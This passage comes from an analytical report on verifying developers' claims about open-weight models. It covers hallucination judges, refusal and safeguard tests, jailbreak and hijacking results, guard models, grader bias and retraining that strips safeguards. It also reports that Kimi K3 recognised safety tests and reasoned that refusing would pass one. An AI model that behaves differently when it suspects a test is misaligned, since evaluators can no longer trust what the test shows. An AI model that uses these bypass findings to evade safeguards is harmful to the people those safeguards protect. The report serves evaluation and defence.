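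A language model given a simple prompt to check summaries for hallucinations agreed with people on just 14% of R1's 50 summaries. People found hallucinations in 46 of them, so a judge that passed every summary would have agreed on 8%. The model's mistake was mostly accepting additions that were true. Telling it to examine each sentence raised agreement on R1 to 78%, but agreement on V3 was only 62%.

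Vectara concludes that customers should use HHEM, a detector it sells, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion and in hallucination looking like a serious problem that HHEM can catch. HHEM was also the judge for the August 2025 leaderboard, where Vectara's own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Vectara did publish the other judges' much lower figures for R1. But a checker who relies on a Vectara rate should confirm it with a second judge and have people read some of the outputs.

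Short factual answers are easier to grade because the grader can compare them with a reference answer. Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to grade AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that when it replaced some of its grading models in August 2026, most models' overall Intelligence Index moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. That is reassuring, although the index averages nine tests and can hide a bigger change in one of them.

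### When Vectara renewed its documents

By late 2025 the best models had similar scores on Vectara's leaderboard. *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* describes a new version that replaces the 1,000 short documents with more than 7,700 private ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara also changed the prompt to forbid models from inferring anything or using their own knowledge, and to limit summaries to a fifth of the original's length.

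| Model | Old documents, August 2025, % | New documents, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 (high effort on the old documents) | 1.4 | Above 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4 | Above 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3 | Above 10 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 44th on the old list to first on the new one, while GPT-5, previously 13th, was no longer close to the leaders. The two rankings cover different models because Vectara left out older ones and limited its new top 25 to models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. Even so, Flash-Lite moved from below GPT-5 to above it.

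The new documents are harder, and Vectara found higher hallucination rates on longer and more technical texts. But it changed the documents and the prompt together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. The stricter prompt should in principle have helped models that add true details, yet several reasoning models still had rates above 10%.

Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b is the most telling case. In August 2025, a developer could have correctly cited its 2.4% hallucination rate as an independent measurement. A few months later, the same tester found a rate more than four times as high on the same kind of task. The first figure was fair for short news articles, but a customer summarising long contracts would have been wrong to rely on it.

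## Checking refusal and safeguard claims

The release table for Heron-1, an invented model, lists a 97% refusal rate on harmful requests. Readers can't interpret that figure without knowing which requests the developer used, who decided what counted as a refusal, and whether the person asking could try again after being refused.

### What a refusal score measures

Requests that openly state a criminal purpose are the easiest to refuse. Dual-use requests are harder, because the same answer could help an attacker or someone doing legitimate work. A developer who tests only openly criminal requests can get a high refusal score for a model that helps with nearly everything else.

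Models differ widely even on the same requests. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on high-risk biology prompts, and the share of expected refusals ranged from 5.6% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.6. The developer does not reliably predict the score, since two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, scored only 41.1% and 28.1%. Of the models tested again later, only Claude Opus 4.8 kept its score.

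When a closed model appears to refuse a request, the refusal may come from a company filter that blocked the request before it reached the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts blocks by the service separately from refusals by the model, because a block hides how the model would have responded. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals recorded for closed models, or 99.5%.

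Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get such a filter unless they install one. Comparing its refusal rate with a closed model's therefore means comparing a bare model with a complete product. This comparison is right for estimating what the public can get out of each, but it doesn't show which developer trained its model better.

A model that refused every request would have a 100% refusal rate, so that rate needs to be reported with the share of legitimate tasks the model completes. At one of its scoring thresholds, *CyberDualEval* found that three open-weight models completed 61.9–68.2% of safe security tasks and 59.3–63.6% of risky ones. Five of the seven closed models completed none of the risky tasks. They also refused every request for a working demonstration of a security flaw, including legitimate requests, so they could complete at most 430 of the 587 safe tasks.

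A person who wants a harmful answer can also keep asking. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Heron-1, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 0.03, so if attempts were independent, at least one of 30 would succeed 60% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent. The model may refuse a request however often someone repeats it, or the requester may learn from each refusal and succeed much more often than the formula predicts.

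In an adaptive test, the attacker learns from the model's answers. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent, compared those three open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8. Opus did better on the fixed tests, and its safeguards held up much better than the open models' on the adaptive tests, which used an automated attacker.

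### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai published no safeguard or agent-security results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no claims to check when it tested the model in July 2026. CAISI's results still show how much a refusal score depends on which requests the test includes.

| Test | What GLM-5.2 faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most, with or without a public jailbreak |
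| Exploit development | 10 ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions | Answered more often than US models and less often than other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking with public attacks | 31 attacks, with four malicious tasks and three kinds of document | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with adaptive attacks | An automated attacker, with one task and one kind of document | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as US closed ones |

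The first two rows come from the same model in the same field. GLM-5.2 usually refused when a request admitted to a malicious purpose, but it never refused to build an attack on a real flaw when the task didn't mention a malicious purpose. If Z.ai had advertised the first result, an outsider could have reproduced it exactly, but customers would still have been misled about what the model would do.

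The samples are small. With no refusals in 10 tasks, the true refusal rate on such tasks could still be as high as 26%, though even that rate would be a weak safeguard. The adaptive hijacking result comes from five runs of a single scenario, which may be why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

For the cyber and biology requests, CAISI graded both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. The second grade matters because jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker can get past a refusal and still receive very little relevant detail.

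For each model, CAISI's cyber score uses the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Using only 30 requests to choose the best jailbreak can overstate how well it works, just as choosing the best of many leaderboard entries overstates a rating. In the hijacking test, CAISI avoided this by using one set of scenarios to choose the attack and another to measure its success.

CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on and the open-weight models with no added filter, as a customer hosting them would. It warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

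A second evaluator, the nonprofit SaferAI, reported a harsher finding. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

CAISI and SaferAI agree on cyber tasks. On biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models, so it must have declined some questions, but SaferAI recorded no refusals. The most likely explanation is that they used different requests, since a model will more readily help with a dual-use task than answer a question that sounds dangerous. It would be wrong to report that GLM-5.2 "refuses nothing" or that it refuses harmful requests in general.

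The British and American institutes reached a similar result for Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. The finding is preliminary and covers only cyber tasks, because K3's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could run. K3 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so the safeguard failure has practical consequences, though the network had no active defenders.

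### Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.3

Z.ai did make a safeguard claim for its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026, the company announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections as systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

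Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) tested GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulations. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly that open weights are dangerous, so it had reasons to welcome this result. Other testers can repeat the work on the public weights, and they should before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

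The test doesn't strictly refute Z.ai's statement. The company said only that it had added several layers of protection, which would be true even if they had stopped no attacks. Only the training comes with the weights, because screening and monitoring run outside the model. A customer who took the announcement to mean that the downloadable model resists misuse would have been badly misled.

### Ten guard models on old and new prompts

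Customers who don't trust a model's own refusals can add a guard model to screen requests and answers. Developers publish scores for guard models too. The largest independent comparison of them in this report, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Young took 1,300 of the prompts from published datasets and wrote the other 145 for the study.

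Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the published prompts but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

Before accepting that explanation, a checker should consider that harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 published prompts (38%) but only 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A guard that passed every prompt would therefore score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one, a drop of about 32 points with no contamination.

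Counting only harmful prompts removes this problem, and Young's tables include nearly all the numbers needed. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767, and got 49 of the 145 new prompts right. Its accuracy on harmless prompts suggests that about 9 of those 49 were harmless. If so, it caught 40 of the 135 new harmful prompts (30%) and 727 of the 800 published ones (91%).

| Guard model | Drop on all prompts, points | Published harmful prompts caught, % | New harmful prompts caught, % | Drop on harmful prompts, points |
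|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 46 | 85 | 38 | 47 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 38 | 83 | 44 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 28 | 33 | 25 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26 | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 7 | 50 | 48 | 2 |

The last three columns are estimates. They use Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts, because the counts for the individual sources add up to 1,545 instead of 1,445. The estimates could be off by several points, since nobody outside the study knows how each guard did on the 10 harmless new prompts.

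The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains almost all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point drop. The model caught few harmful prompts in either set, and scored higher on the published one mainly because that set had more harmless prompts for it to let through. Qwen3Guard's drop remains after accounting for the mix.

Difficulty might explain the lower scores on Young's new prompts. The published prompts tend to ask for something openly harmful, while Young's are set in plausible professional situations. Young also chose styles that seemed likely to succeed, and all the guards with high scores on the published set did much worse on the new one.

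The excess drop, introduced above for contaminated benchmarks, roughly allows for difficulty. WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3 fell by an average of 43 points on harmful prompts, so Qwen3Guard's excess is about 18 points. With 135 new harmful prompts, a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Contamination could explain it, but so could training that focused on openly harmful wording without using the test prompts. If the two comparison guards had also seen the published prompts, the 18 points would be an underestimate.

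Some of the new prompts may not deserve a refusal. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (deceiving people into giving away access). A guard that allows this question is arguably working correctly. The labellers agreed closely on the new prompts, but that shows only that they applied the same standard, and a developer could reasonably have trained its guard to a different one.

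The drop for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was small, but the guard caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set. Young reports that it let through 12.5% of harmful prompts overall, so the software apparently recorded neither verdict for about 38%. In 11.1% of its responses, the guard answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes writing the harmful content it was meant to block. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6% of responses.

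The developers' own scores are hard to compare with these because they use different prompts and measures. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 8B gives an F1 score of 0.939 on an internal English test. F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. To score 0.939, the guard must have caught at least 88% of the harmful items in Meta's test, compared with 22% in Young's.

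Harder prompts could explain part of that difference, but such a large gap on mostly published prompts also raises doubts about the set-up. Young wrote a system prompt for each guard and used rules to interpret its output. In a separate experiment, changing the prompt template moved ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy from 48.6% to 69.3%, but Qwen3Guard's by only a point. Young doesn't report first reproducing any developer's score, which CAISI did with its anchors. Until someone does, the 22% is weak evidence against Meta's figure. Qwen3Guard's result is more reliable, because a faulty set-up wouldn't have let it catch 91% of the published harmful prompts.

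### When the grader misses harmful answers

Testers usually have another language model judge whether each answer is a refusal. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) measured how much the choice of grader matters. Eight models received the same instructions and graded the same 900 answers to harmful prompts from the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They classified each answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish.

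| Grader | Refused | Evaded | Complied | Complied, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 554 | 330 | 9 | 1.0 |
| gemma-2-9b | 428 | 449 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 347 | 482 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 407 | 378 | 110 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 425 | 311 | 152 | 16.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 365 | 325 | 198 | 22.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 349 | 305 | 223 | 24.8 |

The few remaining answers in each row were gibberish or empty. Every grader read the same text, but the highest compliance rate is almost 25 times the lowest. A developer could honestly report that Qwen2.5 gave a harmful answer 1% of the time using the first grader, or about 25% of the time using the last.

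The small graders mostly labeled harmful answers "evaded". Many of those answers delivered harmful content in an innocuous style, and the graders seem to have judged the style. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study's reference grader, labeled 152 answers harmful. Llama-3.1-8B labeled only 8 of those harmful, so it missed about 95%. At that rate, a model that complied with 20% of requests would appear to comply with 1%.

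A checker who looked only at how often graders agree could easily overlook a grader that never flags harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B found no harmful answers among 900 from another open-weight model, Gemma 3 12B, yet it matched the reference grader on 78.0% of them. The reference grader had counted 71.6% of the answers as refusals, so a program that marked every answer "refused" would have agreed with it almost as often.

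The reference grader may itself undercount compliance. In smaller samples, human readers judged that the two models complied in 27.1% and 28.2% of cases, while the reference grader found compliance in 16.5% and 14.9% of the same answers. After weighting, these samples are equivalent to only 59 and 33 answers, so they show the direction of the error better than its size.

Larger graders disagreed much less. Without the three small graders, compliance rates differed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 across four sets of answers. The failure appeared only in general-purpose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to reply with a single word. Bin Safi didn't test models trained specifically as safety graders, or instructions without an "evaded" category.

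Graders can also make the opposite error. Bin Safi cites earlier research which found that crude graders overstate a jailbreak's success when the answer contains nothing useful. CAISI addresses this problem by scoring answers for detail.

The easiest precaution is to publish the number of answers in each category. Anyone who sees 330 evasions and only 9 harmful answers will want to read some of the evasions. Bin Safi also asks testers to publish their exact grading instructions, because a few rulings on borderline answers moved one grader's non-refusal rate by 16.3 points while its compliance rate hardly changed. Heron-1's 97% could shift in the same way, depending on whether the developer counted evasions as refusals.

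### Models that recognise a test

A safeguard test is useful only if the model behaves the same way with real users, which is doubtful if the model can detect a test. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* looked for signs that it did in Kimi K3's written reasoning during biology tests. In about 61% of 2,544 runs, K3 mentioned a grader or a reference solution, or speculated about how the test was made. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, between 10% and 14% for the GPT-5.6 models, and zero for Grok 4.5.

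Most of those runs tested scientific skill. The more relevant result comes from *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which includes a version of its tasks with every mention of evaluation removed. K3 still referred to an evaluation in 29% of those runs, compared with 26% when the instructions made the test obvious. In one run, its reasoning included the point that refusing would count as passing if the task was a safety test. K3 refused in that run, but readers can't tell whether it would have refused without that reasoning.

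LatchBio found these references by searching for keywords, such as "grader" and "reference answer". It calls its rates lower bounds because a model can recognise a test without using any of the listed words. But a keyword search can also overcount, for instance when a model repeats a word from its instructions. Longer reasoning is more likely to contain a keyword, although K3 still had the highest rate after LatchBio adjusted for length.

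The comparison between models is weaker than the finding about K3. LatchBio is fairly confident that other models also recognise tests but are less explicit about it. The keywords could also be missing because a company's service returned only a summary of a model's reasoning. Other Chinese models also seem to be recognising tests more often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their rates rose within a few months from near zero to close to those of American models.

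None of this shows how far recognition raises refusal scores, but a checker can work out a limit. Suppose a model refuses a share R of the requests in a test and recognises the test in a share s of the runs. Even if it refused every time it recognised the test, its refusal rate in the other runs must have been at least

(R − s) / (1 − s).

For Heron-1, where R is 97%, the minimum is about 96% with s at K3's 29% and 92% with s at 61%. A very high refusal score therefore can't be mostly due to recognition that shows up in the written reasoning. A score of 60% is much less secure, since the minimum with s at 29% is only 44%.

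The calculation fails if a model often recognises a test without mentioning it in its output. A better check is to put the same harmful requests in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one, then compare the refusal rates. LatchBio didn't do this for refusals. On its scientific tests, runs in which models showed awareness of the evaluation tended to score lower, so tailoring answers to a supposed grader doesn't always raise scores.

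### After the weights are public

All these tests use the model's weights as the developer released them, but Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the developer of a closed model can correct the model or the filter for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies people already have.

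Removing safeguards is more dangerous when the model is more capable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) compared safeguarded and modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap between the two versions in dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities grew with model size. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore pose very different risks once someone removes their safeguards.

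*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method for building safeguards designed to survive retraining. It tested the biosecurity safeguards against 26 retraining attacks, and the chemical and cyber safeguards against 24 each. By default, an attack consisted of 500 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The method resisted far more of these attacks than earlier methods did. The paper also reported that it was less reliable against some kinds of retraining that differed from those used to train the safeguards.

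Independent tests found such safeguards weaker than they had seemed. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two of the best-known methods, including this one, and defeated them with modest changes to the original test set-ups. They concluded that even evaluating these defences is very difficult, and that researchers should limit their claims to the attacks they have tested.

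*TamperBench* (2026) reports that papers introducing a defence often claim it resists thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences resist several hundred. It also ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and found that the defences developers currently add after a model's main training mostly failed. Another re-test, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), reached a similar conclusion.

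Claims of tamper resistance have survived independent checks less often than any other kind considered so far, but they are also unusually demanding, since a tamper-resistant safeguard has to hold against every way of retraining the model that an attacker can afford. Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make the retraining expensive. A developer could reasonably claim that its safeguard withstood a list of specific attacks at a stated cost, and outsiders could check that.

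Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Casper and colleagues find that this protection can last longer than refusal training when developers remove material on an entire scientific field, but they note that one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

OpenAI made a different kind of safety claim when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It assumed that users would remove the safeguards and tested how dangerous the model would then be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight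 models and didn't substantially advance the state of the art.

This claim is more informative than a refusal rate because it doesn't assume that users leave the model unmodified. But it is self-reported, and it holds only if OpenAI's retraining came close to what a determined attacker could achieve. Outsiders can retrain gpt-oss to check, though few have OpenAI's computing power or training software. The estimate also reflects the methods and tools of 2025, and later ones could make the model more dangerous.

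## Estimating how often claims survive

According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report". A survival rate measures how often claims are confirmed, as the share of a defined set of claims that pass a stated check. No one seems to have measured this rate for open-weight releases as a whole, but two comparisons of published and independent scores allow rough estimates for some kinds of claim.

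### How to build a rate

The method resembles opinion polling.

1. Define the population, such as every benchmark score that developers published with open-weight models in 2026.
2. Draw a random sample from the full list before looking up any independent results.
3. Fix the check and the margin, for example a re-run under the developer's settings that allows a shortfall of up to 3 points.
4. Check every claim in the sample, and count separately the claims that survive, fail, stay undecided or can't be tested.

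Türkoğlu took the first two steps in a study of how developers document their models, listing 64 eligible release reports and drawing 40 at random, with set numbers from each year. A checker could re-run scores from a sample like that.

The fourth step matters because claims without a verdict can change the survival rate. Suppose that out of 100 sampled claims, 48 survive, 12 fail, 10 are undecided and 30 lack the settings a checker needs. The survival rate is 80% among the 60 claims with a verdict, but the rate for all 100 could be from 48% to 88%. Quoting only the 80% assumes that the other 40 claims would survive at the same rate, which is doubtful if some developers withhold settings that flatter their models.

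The checker also has to choose whether to count claims or reports. Türkoğlu looked for controlled tests of novelty claims, which say that some part of a model's design or training is new. In the 2025 reports, only 3 of 27 such claims (11%) had a controlled test, but 3 of the 8 reports containing such claims (38%) included a test of at least one. Nine of the 27 claims came from a single report, on the model LongCat-Flash, and none of those nine had a controlled test. Score tables have the same problem, because one faulty harness can make thirty scores wrong at once, and the checker can avoid it by sampling one score per release.

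About 96 independent claims are enough to estimate the survival rate to within 10 percentage points, even in the worst case, when the true rate is near 50%. A checker would have to run most of those tests from scratch, because 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues collected had results from only one party.

In the remaining 1.8%, or about 900 pairs, scores from different parties differed by more than a 5% threshold 7.2% of the time. When Reuel and colleagues narrowed the comparison to 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 groups (52%) exceeded the threshold. So the parties agreed either 93% or 48% of the time, depending on the denominator. The second figure is more useful, since many of the 900 pairs probably contained no two scores that could be compared. But neither is a survival rate, because the disagreement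 may be between two outsiders, either party may have the higher score, and the threshold doesn't account for chance variation.

### Eight developers on GPQA Diamond

The most encouraging evidence comes from Epoch AI. It compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own measurements for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It divided each gap by the standard error of its own score to get a z-score. The largest z-score was 1, below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

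Four of the eight models have public weights.

| Model | Published score, % | Epoch AI's score, % | Epoch AI's standard error, points | Reporting gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI ran every model under Epoch's standard settings, so the scores passed a check with a new set-up, which is harder to pass than reproduction. The Mistral row isn't quite a self-reported result, because Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score for that model. Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

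Eight passes out of eight sounds conclusive, but eight is a small number. If each claim survives with probability p, all eight survive with probability p⁸. The exact 95% interval therefore runs down to the value of p at which that would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.63.

The result is therefore compatible with a true survival rate as low as 63%. Without Mistral, seven out of seven gives a lower limit of 59%. For the three open-weight models with self-reported scores, the lower limit is only 29%.

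The test was also lenient. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points to count as significantly different. If all eight developers had inflated their scores by 3 points, there would still have been about a one-in-seven chance that all eight passed. The real chance is higher, because Epoch AI's standard errors include noise from the choice of questions, and both runs used the same questions.

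The average gap is more informative about small inflation. The seven self-reported scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's results, with a standard error of about 1 point, and six of the seven are higher. Average inflation of a point or two is quite possible, but an average of 5 points on this test is very unlikely.

The comparison covered only one model per developer, so it left out a failure in Epoch AI's own records. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% across 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings, but the gap is more than three standard errors, so a comparison of every model would not have had a perfect record.

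However, CAISI reproduced the published GPQA Diamond scores of two newer open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. For V4 Pro, the *HF Hub Benchmark Dashboard* (2026), which collects scores listed on Hugging Face, gives 90.1%, and CAISI got 90.4%. With these two, the record for open-weight models is five out of five, which raises the lower limit to 48%.

### 194 matched pairs

In a larger study, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue found much more overstatement. Donahue, a fellow in the AI safety and policy research programme SPAR, compared self-reported and independent scores for the same model and benchmark, using 194 pairs across 15 benchmarks. The self-reported scores were higher by an average of 5.0 points (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55).

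Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. Because many leading open-weight models are Chinese, this is weak evidence that open-weight developers overstate no more than others. It is weak because a non-significant difference doesn't prove the two groups are equal, and because the headline results don't separate open models from closed ones.

The scores came from three collections. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 independent results, LLM Stats supplied 2,315 self-reported ones, and Epoch AI's database supplied some of each. The collections often use different names for the same model, and SPAR's *How We Built This* explains how Donahue used a language model to match the names.

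1. The language model grouped the different names for each developer, such as "DeepMind" and "Google".
2. Within each developer, it grouped the names that referred to the same model and gave each match a confidence score from 0 to 1.
3. When the confidence was below 0.85, it repeated the match three times with increasing randomness. Donahue accepted the match if all three attempts agreed.
4. It matched benchmark names in the same way and kept different editions apart, such as AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

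Each pair then went into a quality tier. A Gold pair has the same model, benchmark version and test method. In a Silver pair, it is uncertain whether one of these matches, and in a Bronze pair, the test methods are known to differ. Kimi K2.5's scores on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools would be a Bronze pair.

Donahue describes the 194 pairs as verified, but the headline results don't give the number in each tier. The same language model did all the verification, which could introduce a consistent bias. An audit of the method found 27 problems, and one of the most serious was a tendency to select the reasoning versions of models.

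The project's website is inconsistent on several figures. The p-value for the comparison of American and Chinese developers is 0.29 in one place and 0.13 in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026). The website also reports the number of benchmarks as both 291 and 350. These discrepancies could easily come from different versions of the data, and they don't affect the conclusions.

Xiaomi reported a score of 83.7% on GPQA Diamond for MiMo-V2-Flash, and independent testing measured 83.5%. The methodology page calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average overstatement, which is puzzling because the average is 25 times as large. The sentence may be a mistake, but a typical gap can be tiny if a few very large ones pull up the average, and Donahue describes the gaps as skewed in that direction.

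An average gap doesn't determine a survival rate. If the 194 gaps were spread symmetrically around 5 points, half of the scores would survive a check that allows a 5-point margin. But if 150 pairs had no gap and the other 44 averaged 22 points, the mean would still be 5.0, and 77% would survive. Donahue's interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which fits either pattern reasonably well. The median gap and the mean for Gold pairs alone would help distinguish the two patterns, but the headline results include neither.

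### Why both results can be right

Epoch AI points out that GPQA Diamond is unusually easy to standardise, whereas Donahue's 15 benchmarks vary more in their set-ups. If a third of the 194 pairs had the 1-point average gap that Epoch AI's comparison suggests, the rest would need to average only 7 points to bring the overall mean to 5. Changing the harness alone can move an agent's coding score by more than 7 points.

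Differences in set-up tend to make the developer's score higher than an outside tester's, because developers can choose settings that suit their model, while an outsider's mistakes usually lower the score. The 5-point gap therefore combines overstatement by developers with understatement by testers, and the average doesn't show how much each contributes.

*Pixtral 12B* (2024), which compares Mistral's image-reading model with its rivals, reports that some open models scored far below their published figures when every model got the same prompt and scoring rule. When Mistral's researchers adjusted the prompt and scoring rule to suit each model, they could generally match or exceed the published scores. The claims therefore failed a new set-up check but passed something close to reproduction. Mistral stood to benefit from its rivals doing badly under the common rules, so its report that their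 scores were recoverable is more believable.

LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* covers 49 of the 193 models whose developers reported coding scores, and compares those scores with independent results and votes on LLM Stats' own coding site. The correlation is 0.79, so developers' claims are a fairly good guide to which models are better at coding, but they could still all be too high. LLM Stats standardises both sets of scores and calls a model "over-claiming" if its self-reported score is high relative to the overall trend. Adding 10 points to every self-reported score would change none of these labels, so they don't provide a third estimate of how often claims survive.

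### Why famous failures can't supply a rate

Reflection 70B and the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick are well known because claims about them failed. A score that an outsider reproduces to within a point rarely makes the news, and the outsider may not publish the result.

Suppose developers make 1,000 claims and 950 of them would survive a check. If people write about half of the failures but only one in a hundred of the survivors, the public record will contain 25 failures and about 10 survivors. A survival rate calculated from that record would be less than 30%, when the true rate is 95%.

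Selection can also make the estimated survival rate too high, because testers mostly check prominent developers and a small company's untested score may be much less accurate. Official checks also have a national bias. By Just Security's count, CAISI has issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, so a rate based on CAISI's work would cover little besides leading Chinese releases.

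The table below sorts well-known cases by the four checks. "Undecided" means the evidence is too weak or mixed for a verdict, and "untested" means none of the independent checks described earlier settles the matter.

| Claim | Reproduction | New set-up | Held-out questions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2: GPQA Diamond scores | Pass | Untested | Untested | Untested |
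| DeepScaleR: gain from reinforcement learning | Untested | Pass | Pass | Untested |
| Open-RS: gain from reinforcement learning | Untested | Fail | Fail | Untested |
| Reflection 70B: original scores | Fail | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| IQuest-Coder-V1: 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified | Untested | Fail | Untested | Untested |
| Racka-4B: level with Qwen3-4B | Untested | Fail | Untested | Untested |
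| Kimi K2.5: 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| GLM-5.2: strongest open model for coding | Untested | Pass | Undecided | Untested |
| GLM-5.2: between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Untested | Undecided | Fail | Untested |
| K2-Think: best open model for mathematics | Untested | Fail | Untested | Untested |
| Llama 4 Maverick: second place on Arena | Fail | Untested | Untested | Untested |
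| DeepSeek R1-0528: 45–50% fewer hallucinations | Untested | Undecided | Untested | Untested |
| Llama Guard 3: F1 score of 0.939 | Untested | Untested | Undecided | Untested |
| GLM-5.3: layered protections against misuse | Untested | Untested | Untested | Fail |
| Tamper-resistant safeguards (2024) | Untested | Fail | Untested | Fail |
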